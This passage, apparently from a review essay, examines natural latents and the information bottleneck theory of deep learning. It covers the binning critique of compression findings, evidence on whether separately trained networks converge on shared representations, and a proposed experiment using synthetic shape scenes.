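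T has to come from X1 alone, because otherwise the equalities can hold without mediation. If X1 and X2 are independent coin flips and T records whether they match, all three quantities in the equalities are zero, but the mediation error is 1 bit.

In *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020), Fischer derived the same conditions almost four years before Wentworth and Lorell defined natural latents. Fischer called the point where these conditions hold the Minimum Necessary Information, and wrote that a summary can reach it only if X1 determines X2. That requirement is too strict, because in the table with two blocks of probabilities, the block satisfies the equalities even though neither observable determines the other. *An Information Bottleneck Problem with Rényi's Entropy* (2021) uses a distribution of the same kind.

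The connection extends to approximate natural latents. Substituting the two errors into the bottleneck formula gives

I(T; X1) − β · I(T; X2) = I(T; X1 | X2) + (β − 1) · I(X1; X2 | T) − (β − 1) · I(X1; X2).

The last term doesn't depend on T, so at β = 2 the bottleneck method minimizes the sum of the redundancy and mediation errors over all latents computed from X1. In the block table, the total error is zero for the block and 0.99 bits for a copy of X1, because the copy keeps 1.99 bits about X1 and only 1 bit about X2. If an exact natural latent exists, it is optimal for every β above 1, so there is no trade-off between compression and prediction.

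For two bits that disagree 1% of the time, no summary T reaches zero. The best one does slightly worse than Alice's hidden digit, which isn't a possible T because it depends on both copies.

In image classification, X1 is a picture and X2 is its label. If every picture has one correct label, the label is the natural latent, and an ideal summary of the picture would contain only the label.

### Fitting, then compressing

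Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied this ideal to neural networks. Each layer of a network computes its output from the layer before, so it can lose information about the label but cannot recover what earlier layers lost. They proposed judging each layer by how close it comes to the best possible trade-off between compression and prediction.

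They also argued that a network has to compress in order to generalize, or do well on examples it wasn't trained on. Their argument uses an earlier bound on the error in estimating I(T; Y) from n examples. The bound is proportional to K/√n, where K is roughly 2 to the power I(T; X). Each extra bit that T keeps about the input therefore doubles the bound, and offsetting this takes four times as many examples. They concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization". However, an upper bound on error shows only that compression is enough for a guarantee, so a network that doesn't compress could still do well. Tishby and Zaslavsky also saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the optimum.

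Two years later, *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported that networks do compress, and come very close to the optimum. The inputs were all 4,096 strings of 12 bits, each with a yes-or-no label that the string almost determined. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each hidden neuron applied the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To calculate information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical. They repeated the experiment with 50 random starting points.

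For the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of passes that followed, they lost information about the input. In networks trained on 85% of the strings, information about the label mostly kept rising during this second phase. In networks trained on only 5%, the layers also lost information about the label.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network's weights using small random batches of examples. Once the network makes few errors, differences between batches affect the weights more than the remaining errors do. The weights then drift at random, and the researchers argued that this erases irrelevant detail. They wrote that their findings, if true of networks in general, could explain "the phenomenal success of Deep Learning".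 They acknowledged that the findings should be tested on larger problems. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they had found the shift to random drift but had not measured information there.

The paper became very influential without passing peer review. By 2020 it had more than 700 citations, according to *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a survey of the field by Bernhard Geiger (not the Geiger who works on causal abstraction). Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which spells his name differently, still listed the paper as unpublished in a peer-reviewed venue.

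### How binning creates compression

The networks in this experiment add no randomness, so the input determines each layer's output T, and I(T; X) equals H(T). If the input varies continuously, H(T) is normally infinite, because specifying T exactly can take infinitely many digits. If the input is one of N examples and no two of them produce exactly the same output, H(T) is log₂ N. For 4,096 strings, that is 12 bits in every layer throughout training, so any lower figure is a result of grouping the outputs into bins.

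In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019; conference version 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues used a single neuron to show the effect of binning. The neuron multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies tanh, and they sort its output into 30 bins.

| Weight | Information about the input after binning (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
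| 100 | 1.2 |

The exact output determines the exact input at every weight, but with a small weight most outputs fall into a few bins near zero, and with a large weight nearly all fall into the two end bins. Training usually starts with small weights and increases them, so the measured information first rises and then falls, which looks like two phases of learning.

Many practical networks instead use the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A single ReLU neuron shows no such fall, since larger weights spread its positive outputs over more bins. Saxe and colleagues reran the original experiment with the original code. The tanh networks compressed as before, but the hidden layers of ReLU networks did not. They found the same difference in larger networks trained on MNIST, using another method to estimate information.

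They then tested whether random drift explains the compression. They trained tanh networks on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness of small batches. The networks still compressed about as much, so random drift was not the cause.

Compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization. A linear network, whose neurons only add up weighted inputs, did well on new examples without compressing. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted, learning accidents of the training examples. In a linear network, multiplying all the weights into a layer by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 also changes the measured information in that layer. The network's answers stay the same, so it generalizes exactly as well.

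One experiment partly supported the original idea. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. The hidden layer's information about the noise rose and then fell, while its total information about the input kept growing. So the network did suppress the irrelevant inputs, but it did so while still learning the task rather than in a separate phase afterwards.

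### The reply and the attempted repairs

The dispute began during the public review of the conference paper. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount that Tishby and his co-author responded that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Their response included a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase, but in 2019 another group reported both phases in that network with its own estimator.

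Better estimators can't settle this, because the quantity they estimate is infinite or constant. Goldfeld and colleagues changed the network instead, adding internal noise that networks in ordinary use don't have. The noise makes I(T; X) finite and meaningful, and they found that compression occurred when the network gathered similar inputs into tight clusters.

Lorenzen and colleagues instead trained networks whose neurons could output only 256 different values, so that they could calculate the information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment. No hidden layer compressed in the ReLU networks, and only the last one did in the tanh networks. The researchers concluded that the critics were right that some networks don't compress, but that the original results were not merely artifacts of binning. Larger networks lost no information even at this low precision.

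The wider literature is just as mixed. Of the 20 entries in Bernhard Geiger's survey, six report compression, five report none and nine report inconsistent results. One of the five is later work by Shwartz-Ziv himself, with Alexander Alemi, on infinitely wide networks. Geiger concludes that the plots often show a geometric effect, with activations shrinking or clustering, and that the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization is more convincing than the evidence for one.

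Theorists have proved other bounds on generalization that involve the information a network keeps about its training data. Like the 2015 bound, they imply that a compressed representation should generalize well, but don't establish whether networks that generalize well are compressed.

### Language models

The theory is still in use. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) assumes the two phases and compares their timing with other sudden changes in training, such as grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) repeats the claim that noise in gradient descent compresses representations.

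The strongest recent support comes from *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which reports that a language model with 7 billion parameters went through both phases during its initial training. The model first gained information about its outputs, then lost information about its inputs and moved towards the optimal trade-off. Smaller models completed the first phase but did not approach optimal compression.

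*What do your logits know?* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that nothing guarantees convergence to the optimum and that even the late layers of language models contain very rich information. This is partly because transformers use residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so tend to preserve information.

These findings are compatible if the measured compression again reflects clustering. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, untrained transformers almost surely lose no information. If that stays true during training, the exact I(T; X) never falls, and the measured decline means that the model represents similar inputs more and more alike. That would still be interesting, but it is a weaker claim than that language models forget irrelevant information.

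### What natural latents escape and what they inherit

Natural latents avoid the central failure of the information bottleneck theory because the theorems are not about training. Whether a natural latent exists depends only on the observables' probabilities, so a network's activation function doesn't affect it. Translation also doesn't require compression. By Theorem 1, a layer that keeps its entire input still determines every natural latent that involves that input. The theorem does not cover how well the network generalizes.

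The broader argument for shared concepts is more open to challenge because it relies on a claim about learners, much like the claim that layers approach the bottleneck optimum. Wentworth and Lorell expect a mind with limited memory to represent a natural latent as a separate variable. But ReLU networks show that a system can predict well on new examples without discarding the information in its input that it doesn't need for prediction.

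Wentworth and Lorell could answer that those networks had capacity to spare. But if scarce memory drove compression, small language models should compress most, and in *Learning is Forgetting* the large model came closer to the optimum. Small models may be under pressure to compress but unable to find the best summary. The memory argument would then be incomplete without an account of which learners can find it.

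The same measurement problem arises for natural latents. Suppose a network sees X1, and a researcher wants to know whether a layer's output T is a natural latent between X1 and X2. If the layer loses no information, T mediates perfectly, but so does the corresponding layer of an untrained network. Whether T is a natural latent then depends on how much uncertainty about T remains given X2. For continuous activations this is usually infinite, so the researcher has to sort the activations into bins, and the choice of bins largely determines the answer. For example, very coarse bins make any T look like a constant. Candidates with few possible values, such as a yes-or-no feature, avoid this problem.

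The information bottleneck has worked better as a training objective than as a description of how networks learn. Fischer trained networks to minimize an objective that, at one setting, is equivalent to the sum of the redundancy and mediation errors. He reported that they were more accurate and more resistant to misleading inputs than networks trained the ordinary way, and that they did not memorize random labels. Researchers could use the same objective to build systems whose internal variables are close to natural latents. But finding natural latents in such a system would not be evidence that other minds form them without being trained to.

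## Whether neural networks represent natural latents, and how to test it

In 2021 Wentworth set out to test whether different minds, including neural networks, form the same abstractions. Most of the experiments he planned have still not been run, and most of the evidence about networks comes from studies with other aims.

### The plan of 2021

Wentworth planned to test each part of the natural abstraction hypothesis by experiment. He would use detailed simulations of physical systems to test abstractability and human-compatibility. To test convergence, he would train networks to predict or act in a simulated world whose abstractions he already knew, then look for those abstractions inside the networks. The results would suggest theorems, and gaps in the theorems would suggest more experiments. He hoped to build a tool, like a thermometer, that anyone could point at a system to read off its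 abstractions in a standard form.

In an early experiment, described in *Computing Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth generated random networks of variables with linear relationships and normally distributed noise. Two distant regions of 110 variables each shared only about three to ten dimensions, depending on the cutoff. When he replaced one region with another, two of the three main dimensions stayed the same. This supports abstractability for one artificial kind of system, but the experiment couldn't test human-compatibility, because people have no words for the parts of a random network.

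Wentworth also suggested a test on simulated solid objects. The test was to compute how small changes in the particles' starting positions and velocities affect the final ones, then find the independent patterns in these effects. He guessed that each pattern would involve the particles of a single recognizable object. A reader tried this with hundreds of particles over more than 1,000 steps, but the computed effects grew explosively even when the arrangement looked stable. Wentworth suspected microscopic chaos. He had also abandoned his own linear approach within six months because of chaos, as he explained in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, and gone back to theory.

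Wentworth first tried a network that classified handwritten digits, but a handful of misclassified or barely correct images dominated every result. He then took two image-generating networks that he had trained separately, found settings at which both produced nearly the same image, and compared the directions in which each could change it. The directions were roughly the same for both networks. Within one network, patches of the image that did not touch depended on the same few internal directions and were otherwise nearly independent, as the hypothesis predicts. He described this work as rough heuristic testing rather than a check of predictions carefully derived from the theory.

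By the end of 2023, natural latents had largely solved the problem of approximation. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update*, the next step was to close the gap between theory and practice, ultimately by building a product and learning from its users. Wentworth and Lorell returned to image generators, this time looking for an internal change that would move one person's head. The earlier experiment had counted any natural-looking movement as a success. Wentworth judged the new results about as good as the old ones, falling short only because the standard was higher.

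*Introduction*, the first post in a series on natural latents for normally distributed variables, describes a hypothetical mature programme in which theorems lead to predictions and predictions lead to experiments, but says that this "mostly hasn't happened yet".

### Studies that come close to measuring the errors

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to measure both the mediation error and the redundancy error of a latent, whether in real data or in a network's activations. Shallow Review's list of the programme's outputs is mainly theoretical. Kirchner's experiments on small language models measured condensation scores, which are related but don't separate the two errors.

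*Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) measures a different kind of redundancy, which is how far the features in an image network's output repeat one another. It takes about a fifth of the features (roughly 102 out of 512) and trains a model to predict each one from the others, using 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. A feature that the others predict well is similar to a weak redund, because it can be recovered if it is lost. But the study doesn't test whether any variable makes the remaining features independent, so it has no counterpart to mediation.

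*Shannon observables* (2025) measures how many of an autoencoder's activations carry the same information about the input image. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. After the first pass through the training data, the layers that reconstruct the image were more redundant than layers of the same size that compress it, and redundancy rose with the width of the narrow layer. This redundancy is across neurons, whereas the natural latents Wentworth and Lorell have in mind are redundant across parts of the world. An engineer can make any variable redundant across neurons by copying it, even one that a single pixel determines.

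### How alike separately trained networks are

Most of the evidence is indirect. Wentworth and Lorell cite three signs that modern networks largely converge: the human-readable structure that researchers find in them, the success of merging and grafting networks, and the work of Minyoung Huh and colleagues.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues found each item's nearest neighbours in each network's activations and counted how many the two lists shared. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. Larger and better language models, given captions, also agreed more with vision models given the matching pictures. The highest agreement between language and vision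 was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With lists of ten neighbours drawn from about 1,000 captioned pictures, chance would give 0.01, so chance does not explain the agreement. But more than eight neighbours in ten differ, and Huh and colleagues left open whether to call the alignment strong or weak.

Some of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that making a network wider or deeper can raise its similarity scores even when nothing meaningful has changed. The paper corrects for this by comparing each score with the scores for randomly shuffled data. After the correction, convergence in the overall shape of the activations largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, including between language and vision, but agreement about how far apart the neighbours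 are did not.

A more striking result concerns text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines and similar systems use to represent a passage's meaning. Translating one model's embeddings into another's normally requires passages that both models have processed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings without any such shared passages. Their method learns to map both sets into a common space from which it can reconstruct either one, while preserving the relationships between passages. At best, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true ones, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The models differed in architecture, size and training data.

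This is translation in a fairly literal sense, but it recovers too much to be evidence for natural latents in particular. Theorem 1 guarantees only that one agent can recover the other's natural latents. The method recovers most of an embedding, including details that appear in only one sentence of a passage. Something besides redundancy must therefore make the embeddings alike, such as developers training most of these models to place similar passages close together.

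Sparse autoencoders give mixed evidence. They find features in a network's activations that people can often interpret, such as mentions of a particular city. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models* (2024) pairs features from different language models and reports that the relationships among the paired features are similar across models. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations of a single language model, changing only the random starting point. For a set of about 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% matched between runs.

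The network was the same each time, so the differences came from the autoencoders and don't show that language models lack natural latents. But a list of autoencoder features is poor evidence about which concepts a model has, since another run would give a different list. Researchers could use existing autoencoders to test whether features that turn up in every run have small natural latent errors more often than features that turn up only once. If they do, that would be evidence for the hypothesis.

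Merging is hard to interpret because most merged networks are copies of one trained network that engineers adapted to different tasks, so their similarity comes from that shared origin. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) merged networks trained from different random starting points. It reordered the neurons of one image classifier to match those of another, then averaged their weights with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the two networks had the same architecture and learned the same task from the same images.

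*Pixels over Symbols* (2026) compares networks that learned decision-making tasks from abstract symbols with networks that learned them from realistic images. The networks trained on symbols were poor models of human behaviour. When the researchers kept these networks' internal (recurrent) weights and retrained only the input layer on images, the networks behaved more like people, and their internal dynamics became indistinguishable from those of networks trained on images throughout. Networks trained on images and then given symbols did not fully converge with networks trained on symbols, and remained more different from them than those networks were from one another. This one-way convergence suggests that the input still matters a good deal.

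### Why similar networks may not share natural latents

Similarity scores can be a very poor guide to natural latent errors. Suppose two networks each describe a picture with 100 independent numbers of equal variance. One number is a perfect record of a natural latent, such as the colour of the light in the scene, and the other 99 are unrelated between the networks. The squared distances between pictures in one network then have a correlation of only 0.01 with those in the other, although both networks contain the natural latent exactly. Now suppose that 99 of the numbers match but record details such as the pattern of one carpet, and one network lacks the number for the light. The correlation is 0.99. A similarity score is therefore weak evidence about natural latents unless researchers know which variables produce it.

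Common training data is the most obvious rival explanation for convergence. Vision and language models learn from photographs people chose to take and captions people chose to write, so even these two kinds of model share a source. Critics who attribute convergence to human-scale data add that the best examples are simple features. Edge detectors appear in many vision networks, but an engineer would derive something similar from first principles for encoding small patches of an image. There is less evidence that networks converge on "dog" or "tree" in the same way. Researchers also notice features they recognize, and may overlook neurons that respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

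Architecture can also lead networks to share variables. If two networks can easily represent only certain kinds of function, they will tend to learn the same ones whether or not those functions match the structure of the world. Finding the same variables across different data and architectures would weaken these explanations, but showing that the variables are natural would still require measuring the errors in the natural latent conditions.

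### What would count against the hypothesis

In the discussion of his post, Harwood found it frustrating that when he pointed out that many systems don't converge on the same abstractions, defenders would agree that this was obvious, then move on to another part of the hypothesis. He asked what would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

One defender answered that if different AI systems' representations of reality, described in terms of natural latents, did not converge, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. He thought the hypothesis held under a restricted set of assumptions, and that the question was how restricted they were. He called it a useful frame, but not something he would bet his life on. Another defender said the hypothesis attributes people's agreement more to their shared environment than to their similar minds. For language models, the practical question was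 then whether, and how soon, they would come to use enough human concepts for people to understand them.

A third reader considered the matter settled because the counting numbers are plainly a natural abstraction. If the hypothesis says only that some natural abstractions exist, one example proves it, however many other candidates fail. Such a hypothesis would do little to show whether an AI system has a particular concept.

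Wentworth expects natural abstractions to form a discrete set. If they do, a mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but won't have a very slightly different one. He compares this to sorting points that lie in six clumps. Different algorithms might find six clusters, or merge them into three or two, and they will disagree slightly about the boundaries, but they won't produce a continuous range of answers between six clusters and one. If capable systems in the same environment had a continuous range of tree-like concepts, that would be evidence against his view. To test this, researchers would first have to decide how much disagreement about a boundary makes two concepts different.

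*Introduction* makes a more mathematical prediction. When two normally distributed observables are correlated in several independent ways, the best approximate natural latent includes the strong correlations and omits any below a threshold set by the permitted mediation error. Correlations usually weaken with distance, so as two observers move apart, their shared concept should lose its components one by one instead of blurring evenly. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, the latent includes two components with correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, but only the first if greater distance lowers the correlations to 0.8 and 0.3. In an experiment, each component would fade gradually and reach zero at a definite distance, because the latent has to carry less information about a component as its correlation approaches the threshold. Real images are not normally distributed, so a failure on them would count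 against the extension of the result, not the result itself.

In his reply to the 2023 review, Wentworth explained why he was working on theory before running large experiments. He wrote that he already had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that the details he was still working out made it hard to tell whether an experiment was measuring the right thing. *The Plan − 2025 Update* adds that trying one thing after another seldom works well unless theory has already narrowed the search. It also argues that even if AI systems take over some of the research, progress will depend on people understanding the foundations well enough to tell real results from worthless ones.

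One reviewer accepted that too much concern with rigour can lead researchers to the wrong questions, but warned of the opposite danger, that people think about important problems for years without producing a result anyone can use. The review also pointed out that interpretability researchers were already making progress on whether different networks learn the same features.

The history of the definitions partly supports Wentworth. An expensive experiment in 2021 would have measured information at a distance, a definition he has since replaced. This is a weaker reason against such experiments now. Wentworth and Lorell have revised the redundancy condition more than once since December 2023, but every version of the definition combines mediation with some form of redundancy, and researchers can estimate the errors for whichever version they choose. The theory may be incomplete, but it is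 definite enough for experiments on a network to contradict it.

### A proposed experiment

When Wentworth was still working with minimal latents, a reader proposed training a network to output a variable that makes parts of its input independent while carrying as little information as possible. One could then check whether ordinary networks, or human scientists, use the same variable. The design below keeps the comparison with ordinary networks and adds a control. It tests whether networks encode a natural latent more consistently than non-natural variables that are equally useful for prediction.

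Computer-generated scenes are the best place to start, because their probabilities are known. Each scene has a left side and a right side with a gap between them. Each side contains a circle, a triangle and a square, and each shape is black or white with equal probability. The two circles always have the same colour. The two triangles have the same colour 89% of the time, and so do the two squares. The colours of different kinds of shape are independent, as are all the sizes, positions and textures. The table compares the two candidate latents, with all figures in bits.

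| | Colour of the circles | Colours of the left triangle and left square |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the right side | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Entropy | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Mediation error | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy error, left side | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy error, right side | 0 | 1.00 |

The circles' colour is an exact natural latent for the two circles. The other candidate predicts the right side equally well, but as a latent for the triangles and squares it is no better than a constant, which has a mediation error of 1 bit. The best exact mediator for those shapes has redundancy errors totalling about 0.72 bits. The colours of all three shapes on the left side are equally easy to see, so the candidates differ only in how they relate to the right side.

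The experiment has six steps:

1. Fix the observables in advance. They are the left and right circles for the natural latent, and the left and right pairs of triangle and square for the control. This prevents either side from choosing a more convenient division after seeing the results.
2. Measure the errors in the finished pictures, since blur or poor contrast could hide a colour. A classifier that guesses the circles' colour from one circle has an average logarithmic loss, in bits, that can't be lower than the true redundancy error. If this loss is below 0.01 bits on both sides, the latent passes. The mediation error is zero because the program gives the circles nothing else in common. For scenes without a known program, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes one way to construct a candidate.
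3. Train 20 similar networks to predict the right side from the left. They have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights and in which scenes they see. Add noise to a middle layer of fixed size, to limit how much information it can carry.
4. Train 20 dissimilar networks on the same task. Vary their architecture, the sharpness of the pictures, the amount of noise, and how much each shape counts towards the training score. On average, the circle should count for as much as the triangle and square together.
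5. Compare every pair of networks within each group. Rotate one network's middle layer to match the other's as closely as possible on one set of scenes. Then train a linear classifier to read each left-hand colour from the first network, and test it on the second network with new scenes. Only rotations are allowed, because sufficiently flexible maps can align almost any two networks.
6. Repeat everything with the triangles, and then the squares, as the shapes that always match. This rules out the possibility that circles are simply easier for networks to represent. An interchange intervention can also check that the networks use the colours that the classifiers read.

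Theorem 1 guarantees part of the result. If a network predicts the right side perfectly from its middle layer, that layer is a mediator and must determine the circles' colour. It must also keep the colours of the left triangle and square, because they affect the odds on the right. The experiment therefore tests how networks represent this information, and which part they lose when they can't keep it all. A pilot study should set the noise so that the classifiers do better than chance but are not perfect, since otherwise neither candidate could do better than the other.

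Wentworth and Lorell's arguments about limited memory and unreliable inputs imply that classifiers for the circles' colour should transfer better than the other kind in both groups. The advantage should be larger among the dissimilar networks, because they have less in common apart from the world they observe. Harwood attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities between systems. If he is right, both kinds of classifier should transfer well among the similar networks and worse, by about the same amount, among the dissimilar ones.

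If the circles have no advantage, the result would count against the claim that minds represent natural latents as separate variables, but it would not affect the theorems. If they do have an advantage, Harwood could reply that the circles' colour takes less memory to store, since it takes one bit to predict one bit and the control takes two. The design can't remove this difference, because the extra bit is the control's redundancy error. But comparing networks with different amounts of noise can show how much the advantage depends on scarce memory. If the advantage disappears when there is very little noise, then convergence depends on a constraint that the networks share, which is closer to Harwood's view. If it persists, the memory limit can't be the whole explanation.

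A positive result would cover only black and white shapes, so the next step would be photographs, with two distant patches as the observables and something like the colour of the daylight as the latent. Redundancy would be fairly easy to measure with classifiers, as before. To estimate the mediation error, researchers would compare how well a model predicts one patch from the latent alone and from the latent plus the other patch. The difference would be only an estimate, because a poor model could make it too large or too small. The two patches also share much more than daylight, including the season, the place and the camera, so a small set of variables that passes both tests may not exist.
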